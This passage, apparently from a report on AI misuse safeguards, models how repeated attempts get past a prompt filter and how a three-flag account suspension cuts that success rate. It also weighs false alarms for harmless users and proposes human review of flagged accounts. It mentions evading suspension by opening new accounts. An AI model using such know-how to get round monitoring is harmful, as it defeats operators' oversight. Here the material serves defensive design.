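Someone who tries many edits usually triggers some flags before one gets through. In the earlier example, a person who made fifty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 92% of the time. If the filter flags every failure and the operator suspends the account after three flags, the chance falls to 14%, unless the person opens another account.

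Counting flags works less well for harmless users who are often flagged. Someone who sends 200 prompts a month to a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate has about a 1 in 870 chance of getting three or more flags. For a user whose spelling or dialect raises that rate to 1%, the chance is 32%. Three flags should therefore lead to a human review of the original prompts rather than automatic suspension. The reviewer should also see prompts that scored just below the threshold, because the successful attempt may be among them.

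There is little published evidence on how well such reviews work. Kramár and colleagues say their work can supplement user-level measures, but they studied only prompt monitoring. An operator can at least measure how many flags accounts collect before a reviewer confirms misuse, and how many reviewed accounts turn out to be harmless.
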